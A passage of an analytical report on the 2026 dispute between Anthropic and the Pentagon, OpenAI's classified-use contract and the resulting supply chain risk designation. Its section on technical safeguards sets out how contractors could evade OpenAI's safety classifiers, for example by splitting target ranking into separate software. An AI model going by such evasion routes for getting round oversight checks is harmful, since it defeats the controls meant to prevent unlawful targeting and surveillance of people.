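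An enemy could also put pressure on the supplier instead of attacking the network. Taiwan hesitated to adopt Starlink partly because Tesla, another of Musk's companies, made roughly half of its new cars in Shanghai, and officials doubted that he would keep the service on if Beijing objected. The European Union set aside 2.4 billion euros for its own satellites, partly because of similar doubts. Employees, investors and activists can also put pressure on a supplier. Ynet describes Microsoft's decision as a result of an organised campaign by all three groups, and a military could reasonably worry that another such campaign would succeed during an offensive.

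The best argument for letting a supplier stop concerns the people its service is used against. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank had no part in Microsoft's contract, could not vote for the government that was recording them, and mostly had no way of knowing about the archive. Human Rights Watch (2025) considers Israel's surveillance of them instrumental in crimes against humanity. The Israeli military considers its work lawful, so under an "any lawful use" clause its own lawyers would have decided whether the surveillance was allowed. Microsoft, which stored the recordings, was one of the few parties outside the Israeli state that could do anything about it. The Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* emphasises that, under the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should take extra care in conflict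 zones. A company that learns of a serious breach and continues its service shares responsibility for it.

Unit 8200 could also have avoided much of the risk. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that human rights laws in Europe might lead to orders restricting cloud services, and a source familiar with the project told +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost significantly less than using Microsoft's. The unit went ahead with Microsoft anyway. Ukraine didn't have that choice because its satellite network had just gone down in an invasion.

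The two suppliers also acted differently. Microsoft enforced a rule it had published, investigated for about six weeks, discussed its decision with the customer and did not cut off cyber defence services. SpaceX, on Reuters' account, acted on one man's order during a battle and gave the soldiers no warning. A contract could allow Microsoft's approach and forbid SpaceX's, for example by requiring notice and obliging the supplier to keep a service running until any operation under way has ended. Those terms would have protected the troops at Beryslav, but they would have done less for the people in Unit 8200's archive, because a customer can use a notice period to move its data elsewhere.

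## How the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for about five months over what a new contract should say, and the military used Claude throughout. Unlike SpaceX and Microsoft, Anthropic never cut back a service its military customer was already using. Much of the evidence, including emails between the negotiators that became public on 30 June 2026, comes from two lawsuits Anthropic filed after the Pentagon excluded it.

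### The relationship before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June of that year and was the first leading developer to put models on the government's classified networks. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material because the ordinary version may refuse to work with it.

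Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always contained the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

For a long time these limits did not seem to worry the Pentagon. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which let the company support classified projects. In June 2025 officials also approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it is undisputed that government customers had only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions.

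The Pentagon came to depend on Claude. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes it as reportedly the only leading model on the department's classified systems. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders were alarmed when they realised how indispensable Anthropic was and that they might lose access.

### The demand for all lawful uses

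Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and read its contracts with developers. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found 25 pages of things he could not do with Claude, including planning strikes with missiles or bombs. He thought the terms would suit an insurance company better than a military, and he blamed Biden administration officials for accepting them. But those officials were not solely responsible, because Anthropic's $200 million agreement dates from July 2025, six months into President Trump's second term.

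Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as saying that an AI company cannot sell to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things". His complaint about strikes was reasonable, because armed forces plan strikes every day and a supplier that objects to this should probably not sell them planning software.

When the two sides began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, the platform for the Pentagon's whole workforce, in September 2025, the Pentagon demanded that it, its contractors and its subcontractors be free to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says the Pentagon had not insisted on such a term before.

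Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions and keep only the two limits. Those limits allowed an officer to use Claude to plan a strike that people would carry out, so the company had given up much of what Michael first objected to. But in January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, which left Michael little room to make an exception for one supplier.

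### Anthropic's reasons for the two limits

On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said today's models cannot match the critical judgment professional troops show every day. Anthropic later told the appeals court that a mistake could kill American service members as well as civilians. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and where they fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

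The Pentagon could answer that it is responsible for judging whether a weapon is reliable. It tests each Claude model before approving it for operations, and its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing. The Pentagon also knows more than Anthropic about the conditions in which Claude would have to work, though Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails.

On surveillance, Anthropic's main argument was that the law is out of date. Amodei told Michael that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He feared that a model could use data the government buys lawfully to work out the attitudes and loyalties of much of the population. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a problem that better training could fix.

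Michael found the objection "sort of nuts", because AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale. He has a point about privacy, since the people whose data the companies collect rarely meaningfully agreed to it. But a government, unlike a company, can arrest people, prosecute them or put them on a watch list, so a list of citizens' presumed loyalties is more dangerous for a government to have.

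### The Pentagon's reasons for refusing them

The Pentagon mainly objected to giving a supplier any say over lawful operations, since voters cannot remove the head of a company. If one company could rule out two lawful uses, another could rule out ten, and commanders would have to remember which missions each company's software could be used for.

Officials also thought the existing rules were enough. Michael pointed to the restrictions, policies and safety tests that the Pentagon and other agencies already impose. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who said the department has to obey US law whatever Anthropic's policy says. On this view, Amodei should take his complaint about outdated surveillance law to Congress.

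The Pentagon also denied that it wanted to do either of the things Anthropic feared. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Michael said that domestic surveillance was a matter for other agencies, such as the FBI.

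Yet Michael told Pirate Wires that the Pentagon does want autonomous weapons. His example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with interceptors in orbit. Its operators might have 90 seconds to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose a weapon, which he considers too little time for people. His statement is compatible with Parnell's if "human involvement" includes switching the system on beforehand. But a weapon that then picks its own targets is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

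Finally, Michael argued that nobody could list in advance every exception a department of three million people might need. The official who spoke to Albergotti said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Officials did not want commanders to find out during an operation that they needed a company's permission.

### The disputed phone call

Michael used scenarios to test how the limits would work. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, and only an AI system can aim a laser quickly enough to stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. He says Anthropic offered an exception for the drones. Amodei's response to the missile scenario is disputed.

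In a court declaration of 24 March 2026, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception. Earlier in March he had told Pirate Wires that 20 people in the room could confirm his account. An Anthropic spokesman told Albergotti it was "patently false" that Amodei had suggested officials seek permission to intercept missiles, and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defence. NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* quotes a source who also said that the changes Anthropic offered in December would have allowed wide use in missile and cyber defence. The government's accounts vary. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the scenario involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and that the meeting took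 place in January.

Both sides could be partly right. Amodei may have said that the Pentagon could call about cases nobody had foreseen, while his drafts already covered missile defence. The drafts matter more because soldiers would have worked under the signed text, not a remark in a meeting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

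The scenario is also unrealistic. Nobody can connect a language model to an interceptor in 90 seconds. Engineers would have to build, test and approve such a system long before an attack, and the Pentagon's lawyers would raise the contract terms during that work. Anthropic also could not have switched off a deployed model during the attack.

Still, the scenario illustrates a real problem. If a limit is vague, Pentagon lawyers may refuse to approve a useful system because a supplier might object. Anthropic could reduce that risk by writing exceptions for whole categories, such as missile defence, but each new category would need another negotiation.

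### The emails

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic would return with a revised position. Amodei restated the two limits. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

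Michael also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. That made Anthropic's offer on missile defence much less useful to him, because software that identifies hostile aircraft for a defender can do the same for an attacker. But the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction by exempting some defensive systems from senior review.

Both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael suspected that Anthropic was leaking details of the talks to recruit researchers from OpenAI and win customers who disliked Trump. Amodei complained about what senior officials were telling reporters.

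Critics had another reason to be suspicious of Michael, because disclosures show that he had held shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. However, his position in the talks matched what Hegseth had ordered for every supplier.

On 15 February, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent may have been lost in the "back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). A military operation had already made the disagreement worse.

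### The operation to capture Maduro

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that included air strikes. They used Claude through Palantir's software, though officials have not said what Claude did. The government says an Anthropic executive later asked a Palantir executive about Claude's role. The Palantir executive was alarmed and told the Pentagon.

Michael calls this the "trigger point" of the talks. He accuses Anthropic of seeking classified information and of implying that it might withdraw Claude, or add a safeguard to block an operation, if it disapproved of the raid. A senior official told Axios, more mildly, that the question was asked in a way that implied Anthropic "might disapprove". Anthropic denied raising any concern and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Metz says in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s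 Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that a 15 February Wall Street Journal report on the exchange worsened existing tensions.

There is little evidence of a threat. The government's record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's performance, the legality of the raid or something else, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the raid. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it excluded the company, that he had no objection to that use. Michael wrote in March that the contract with Palantir "clearly permitted" it.

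The Pentagon's alarm is still understandable. After the Starlink outage in Ukraine, officials could not be sure what another supplier might do, and Anthropic could at least withhold its next model.

The episode also shows how hard it is to enforce a usage policy on classified work. Asking questions was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn whether customers were following its terms, but a question about a secret operation looked like interference to the Pentagon.

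### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute. He also said other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic was by then the only one of its peers not supplying the Pentagon's new internal network, as Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) reported. Amodei repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

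Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

#### What the Defense Production Act allows

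Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. In 2020, Trump used the act to make General Motors give priority to government orders for ventilators.

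Hegseth could have tried to use the act against Anthropic in two ways. The simpler was to order the existing Claude Gov without the two limits in the contract. Anthropic already made the product, so the legal fight would have been about the terms. The act's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, because it has never sold a model without one. The government could have replied that the phrase covers terms like price and payment, and doesn't let a seller control how the military uses what it buys.

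The more ambitious option was to make Anthropic change the model itself, not just prioritize an order. Axios reported that Hegseth threatened to force the company to "tailor its model to the military's needs", which could mean training Claude to stop refusing certain requests. The same regulations let a company reject orders for things it does not supply, and Anthropic might have argued that forcing its engineers to write new software violated their freedom of speech. Albergotti suggested that the act might not cover software at all. He compared the dispute to the FBI's attempt to make Apple unlock an iPhone, which left the legal question unresolved because the FBI found another way into the phone.

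#### Why the two threats conflict

Designating a product a supply chain risk implies that it is too dangerous for sensitive systems, but ordering it under the Defense Production Act implies that national defence needs it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later considered this contradiction evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

The threats are consistent if the Pentagon considered the two limits themselves the danger, since it could remove that danger either by forcing Anthropic to drop them or by doing without Claude. But this explanation fails if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, because it should not force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software for military operations.

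If Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, exclusion would put much of its other business at risk. Under compulsion, the military would get Claude without the limits even if Anthropic refused. But exclusion would also hurt the government, because the Pentagon needed Claude. An official told Axios that the only reason the talks continued was that "we need them and we need them now".

### The refusal

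On 26 February Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In a public statement the same day, he said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand but was not leaving the negotiations (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026). He added that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and repeated his offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, which the company later challenged in court.

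### Why the two sides could not settle

If the Pentagon never meant to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, it would have lost nothing by accepting a ban on those uses, but by the same logic Anthropic would have lost nothing by dropping the ban. Because this argument applied equally to both sides, it could not settle the dispute.

The Pentagon's assurances also did not cover everything Anthropic wanted to forbid. Parnell said that mass surveillance was illegal, but Amodei's main example of it was the analysis of data that the government can lawfully buy. A promise not to build weapons "without human involvement" could still allow a weapon that chooses its own targets after a person activates it.

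Even a sincere promise might not last, because officials leave, presidents rewrite policies, and a war can make an unplanned use of AI seem urgent. Anthropic wanted a contract that would still hold after such changes, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to respond to them without asking a supplier. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide in cases that the contract did not settle.

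More precise wording could have narrowed the disagreement. The contract could have explicitly allowed missile defence and forbidden the use of purchased data to profile Americans who were not under investigation. Commanders would then have had fewer reasons to consult Anthropic. But the Pentagon would still have had to accept a limit set by a supplier rather than by law, and other developers could have asked for the same. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created the company.

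Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported in March that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to allow any lawful use. The two sides may have been close to agreeing on which uses to allow, but they had not agreed on who would decide whether to allow future uses.

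## OpenAI's agreement for classified use

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the phrase Anthropic had refused, "all lawful purposes", but said the Pentagon could not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The company thought its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

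OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their deal within days. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) quoted a source who thought the two were "not close to getting a deal". *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, dates the start of the final negotiations to Wednesday 25 February, two days before the signing. OpenAI said it wanted to calm the fight between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), by the following Monday Sam Altman was telling staff that he should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

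### The clause on weapons

The published text of the agreement lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational needs and established safety procedures. It then bars the system from "independently" directing autonomous weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The ban applies only where another rule already requires human control. No statute specifically requires it, and the standard in Directive 3000.09 is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not mean the same thing. Suppose the Pentagon wants a model to pick targets for a group of unmanned boats inside a marked zone. Senior officials review the weapon and decide that the commander who draws the zone exercises enough judgment. The Pentagon can then argue that no policy requires human control of each shot, so the clause allows this use.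 Anthropic's limit would have prohibited it whatever the officials decided.

The word "independently" narrows the ban further. If a sailor watches a screen and can call off an attack, the Pentagon might say that the model is not directing the boats independently, even though its own directive would class the boats as autonomous weapons.

The limit on high-stakes decisions works the same way, because it covers only decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". It would not cover social credit scores, OpenAI's own example, unless a law or policy already required a person to approve them.

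Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* discusses a remark by Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called the guardrails "not really operative except as window dressing". He is right that the weapons clause requires almost nothing of the Pentagon beyond its existing obligations. But the clause gives OpenAI grounds it would otherwise lack to end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks its own rules.

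### From private information to purchased data

For intelligence work, the February text requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives. It then forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". The grammar is odd, but this most likely means that the Pentagon may monitor Americans as far as those authorities allow. They do little to restrict buying data. Axios pointed out that the phrase "private information" would also have excluded the location records, browsing histories and financial details that brokers sell. The February text therefore probably allowed the use that worried Amodei most.

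The same paragraph rules out domestic law enforcement except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit it. That act generally keeps the armed forces out of police work, so this limit too follows the law.

After a public backlash, Altman went back to Emil Michael, and on 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences for the agreement. The first forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". When Axios saw the wording, the two sides had agreed on it but had not formally signed it.

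This was a real concession. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, thinks the restriction on commercial data goes beyond current law. It also goes beyond what Anthropic asked for in one respect. The new sentences don't contain the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American would seem to be covered.

Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer and looked for ways around the wording. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines surveillance, roughly, as intercepting communications, so the lawyer would argue that analysing records the government has already bought isn't surveillance. The lawyer would also argue that tracking and monitoring suggest watching someone over time, so a single query for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and then booked a trip to New York would be neither. This reading has a weakness, since the sentence expressly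 mentions the "use" of purchased data and judges usually try to give every word some effect. But Pentagon lawyers would apply the wording first, in secret, and OpenAI would have to learn of the query before it could object.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may matter more. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 per cent were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

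OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this meaningful because those agencies buy a lot of data and have the widest surveillance powers. He asks what happens when a joint task force includes their staff, or when an intelligence agency asks another part of the Pentagon to run a search for it.

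OpenAI quoted the new surveillance clause word for word but has not published any wording for this exclusion. Carson told NBC News that he had "reluctantly come to the conclusion that this provision doesn't really exist", according to the San Antonio Observer. He has no direct evidence for that, and Altman said publicly that serving those agencies would take "a follow-on modification" to the contract. But the Pentagon could have "affirmed" the exclusion in a letter or a conversation, either of which would probably bind it less than a contract clause.

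### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon must follow current standards even if the government later loosens them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, wrote that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

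Most lawyers who have commented disagree. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) go through the text clause by clause and conclude that "lawful" means lawful on the day the Pentagon uses the system. Their best argument is that parties who want to fix the law at a certain date say so in a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements, and the published text does not include one. They also cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed to follow "all applicable statutes" and the Supreme Court took this to include statutes that Congress passed later.

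Howard and Versweyveld also argue, correctly, that the government cannot sign away its power to make new laws, but this has little bearing on OpenAI's claim. If Congress allowed more kinds of autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would not have to put OpenAI's model in them, and it could keep a stricter promise without breaking any law. *Winstar* slightly supports OpenAI's position, because the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on whether the Pentagon made such a promise.

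The only sign that the contract ties any rule to a particular version is that it cites Directive 3000.09 as "dtd 25 January 2023" when it requires testing in realistic conditions. Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology that the date suggests a link to that version, but that nobody can be sure without the unpublished wording around it. The surveillance rules carry no such date, so OpenAI has probably fixed, at most, the testing requirement to the 2023 version.

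That sentence could still be useful because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to revise the directive. If a new version weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 tests, provided its reading is correct. It could not use the 2023 directive to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, because that version allows such weapons.

### What the technical safeguards can stop

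OpenAI relies on technical safeguards for protections that the contract does not provide. It runs the models only in the cloud, operates the safety stack itself, updates the classifiers when it sees fit, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. It also says it won't supply models with the "guardrails off". If officers find a way around a classifier, OpenAI can change the classifier without renegotiating the contract.

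How many violations a classifier catches depends on what the request contains. It can recognise a request to choose which of twelve vehicles to strike, but it would have more trouble with the surveillance limit. A table of phone locations looks the same whether an agency bought it or obtained it with a warrant, and it may not show which phones belong to Americans.

The Pentagon defines fully autonomous weapons by whether a person selects the target, not by where the software runs, so OpenAI's argument that such weapons would require edge deployment fails. Astral Codex Ten compares a model in the cloud to a pilot who steers a drone from another continent.

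An OpenAI model running only in the cloud could still choose a drone's targets without human approval. The drone could send a picture to the data centre every ten seconds, the model could reply with the coordinates of the vehicle it ranks as most important, and simple software on board could fly the drone into it. The delay would make this useless for shooting down a missile, but would hardly matter against parked trucks. Jamming could break the drone's radio link, but not a cable connecting a data centre to a gun that defends a fixed base. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought a cloud-only promise made no difference, because the military would run such a model in the cloud anyway.

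The restriction's more modest benefit is that every request must pass through a system OpenAI controls. In the drone example, a classifier might detect the stream of pictures and the requests for coordinates. A contractor could make detection harder by asking the model only to describe each vehicle and using other software to do the ranking.

All this assumes that OpenAI may block a lawful request, but the published clauses don't settle whether it may. According to one legal view that thezvi reports, a developer bound by an "all lawful use" clause may design safeguards to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests only if the contract forbids the use. If that is correct, the March wording not only reassured the public but also gave OpenAI a contractual reason to block the profiling of Americans, while OpenAI has no comparable reason to block a lawful autonomous weapon. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI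 researcher, has suggested that the safeguards can block some lawful uses. If so, Astral Codex Ten finds it strange that OpenAI has neither stressed the point nor published the clause that guarantees it.

The cleared staff are a weaker check than OpenAI's description suggests. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Under the 27 February amendment, OpenAI's engineers help government employees set up and use the system, and they may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. OpenAI says that safety researchers will be "in the loop" as well. But according to the released text, the engineers' job is to make the system work for the customer, so they are poorly placed to police its use.

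### What the public cannot check

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment. The section might confirm OpenAI's discretion over the safety stack or give the Pentagon a way to override that discretion. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for xAI and Google, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which might contain one.

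The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document in the release, a version of the contract under which OpenAI would deliver "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. OpenAI says the version containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates" was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

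The government's handling of the document makes it hard to know whom to believe. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was labelled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then said that it was not the final one. The 27 February amendment has the same "Mission Models" heading, but the text beneath it is blacked out. The denials may well be accurate, since both parties would take a risk by lying about a document that a court could order them to produce. Even if the document was not final, the papers show that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, at a time when OpenAI was offering refusals as one of its main protections.

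OpenAI has also not disclosed some ordinary contract terms. It says it could end the contract if the government broke it, but Tillipman notes that the company has not said how much notice it must give or whether the Pentagon would get time to fix a breach. OpenAI also has not shown who decides when the two sides disagree about what is lawful.

OpenAI has not announced any change to the terms since 2 March. When the Pentagon listed its classified suppliers on 1 May, OpenAI said that its deal was the one it had announced two months before, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *US Military Reaches Deals With 7 Tech Companies to Use Their AI*. In July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth for the full contracts and asked whether OpenAI's wording had changed since 28 February. She said the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful operational use"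 standard.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

| | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A lawful weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement | Forbidden | Allowed unless a law or policy requires human control |
| Profiling many Americans from purchased data | Forbidden | Probably allowed in the February text; forbidden in March if "deliberate" |
| Deliberately tracking one American | Allowed | Apparently forbidden since March |
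| Stopping a request as it happens | Claude's trained refusals | Trained refusals, and classifiers that OpenAI says it runs |

Anthropic's written terms gave it more control over weapons than OpenAI has, because Anthropic's ban did not depend on Pentagon policy. The two companies' surveillance terms are closer than critics of the February text expected, though OpenAI's have more qualifiers.

In practice, OpenAI may have more control than Anthropic had, if its description of the safety stack is accurate. The size of the difference depends on what Anthropic could do, and accounts of that conflict. According to thezvi, Claude Gov also had classifiers that could refuse requests, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor what users asked. The federal court in California found that Claude Gov's monitor did not allow either. The court's account is more reliable because it rests on evidence from both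 sides.

The Pentagon probably chose OpenAI over Anthropic because it wanted the final say over permitted uses. OpenAI's weapons clause leaves the Pentagon to decide what its own policy requires, whereas Anthropic wanted exceptions that would hold even when the Pentagon considered a use lawful. Tillipman finds it ironic that a company able to change its classifiers overnight may constrain the military more than a written ban would. Officials may have objected less to classifiers because a blocked request looks like a product limitation and can be renegotiated quietly, or because the unpublished terms may let them override the block.

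This does not explain the March wording, which restricts the analysis of purchased data. According to thezvi, the Pentagon had insisted on that use in its last talks with Anthropic. By 2 March, however, it had excluded one leading developer and had strong reason not to lose another, and Axios reported that the OpenAI deal looked shaky unless it addressed surveillance. The wording also lets the Pentagon present the limit as its own understanding of the law. An official told Axios that the new language proved the fight with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

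Personal relations also played a part. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly through his blog posts. The official who spoke to Axios accused Anthropic of "personal vendettas". Both remarks are self-serving, but they fit the evidence that the Pentagon took three days to give OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic for months.

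### xAI and the other suppliers

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed first. By 23 February it had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, and it has not publicly claimed any limits of its own. Officials then insisted that Google and OpenAI accept the same standard. A supplier that accepts such a clause gives up its right to object but can still interrupt a service it runs, as happened to Ukrainian troops using Musk's Starlink.

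On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes them all as covering "lawful operational use" on networks for secret and more highly classified data. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). Michael said on television that day that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

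The eight companies' terms may not be identical. A person familiar with one company's agreement told the Associated Press that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. The report doesn't name the company, and without the agreement's text it is unclear whether these are prohibitions or statements of intent. Warren asked Hegseth whether he had offered any of the eight companies something he had not offered Anthropic.

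Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot, and Reflection also works on open models, though Warren noted in July that it had yet to release one. This difference from OpenAI matters more than contract wording. Unless the licence forbids it, the Pentagon can copy an open model onto its own computers, retrain it to refuse less and, if it is small enough, install it on a drone. The developer then cannot restrict the model's use by updating a classifier or withdrawing a service.

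## Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and the court rulings

While OpenAI was closing its deal, the government took five measures against Anthropic between 27 February and 6 March 2026: an order from President Trump to every federal agency, a ban by Hegseth on defence contractors' dealings with Anthropic, two formal designations as a supply chain risk under different statutes, and an instruction to remove Claude from Pentagon systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A judge in California blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation.

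### Five measures in eight days

Trump posted his order, which cited no statute, on Truth Social at 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every agency to stop using its technology at once. Agencies that relied on Claude, such as the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

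Agencies began to comply the same day, including several with no defence role. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its platform for other agencies, and the director of the federal housing finance regulator announced that the agency was ending all use. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

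Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour after Trump. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and said the company would keep supplying Claude for up to six months. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude even for its civilian business. Several law firms warned their clients about the ban. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it and asked the court to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Hegseth never withdrew the statement.

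The formal designations came on 3 March, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the other under section 4713 of title 41. Anthropic received notice the next day. According to Anthropic's brief, the full section 4713 determination did not reach the company until 19 March.

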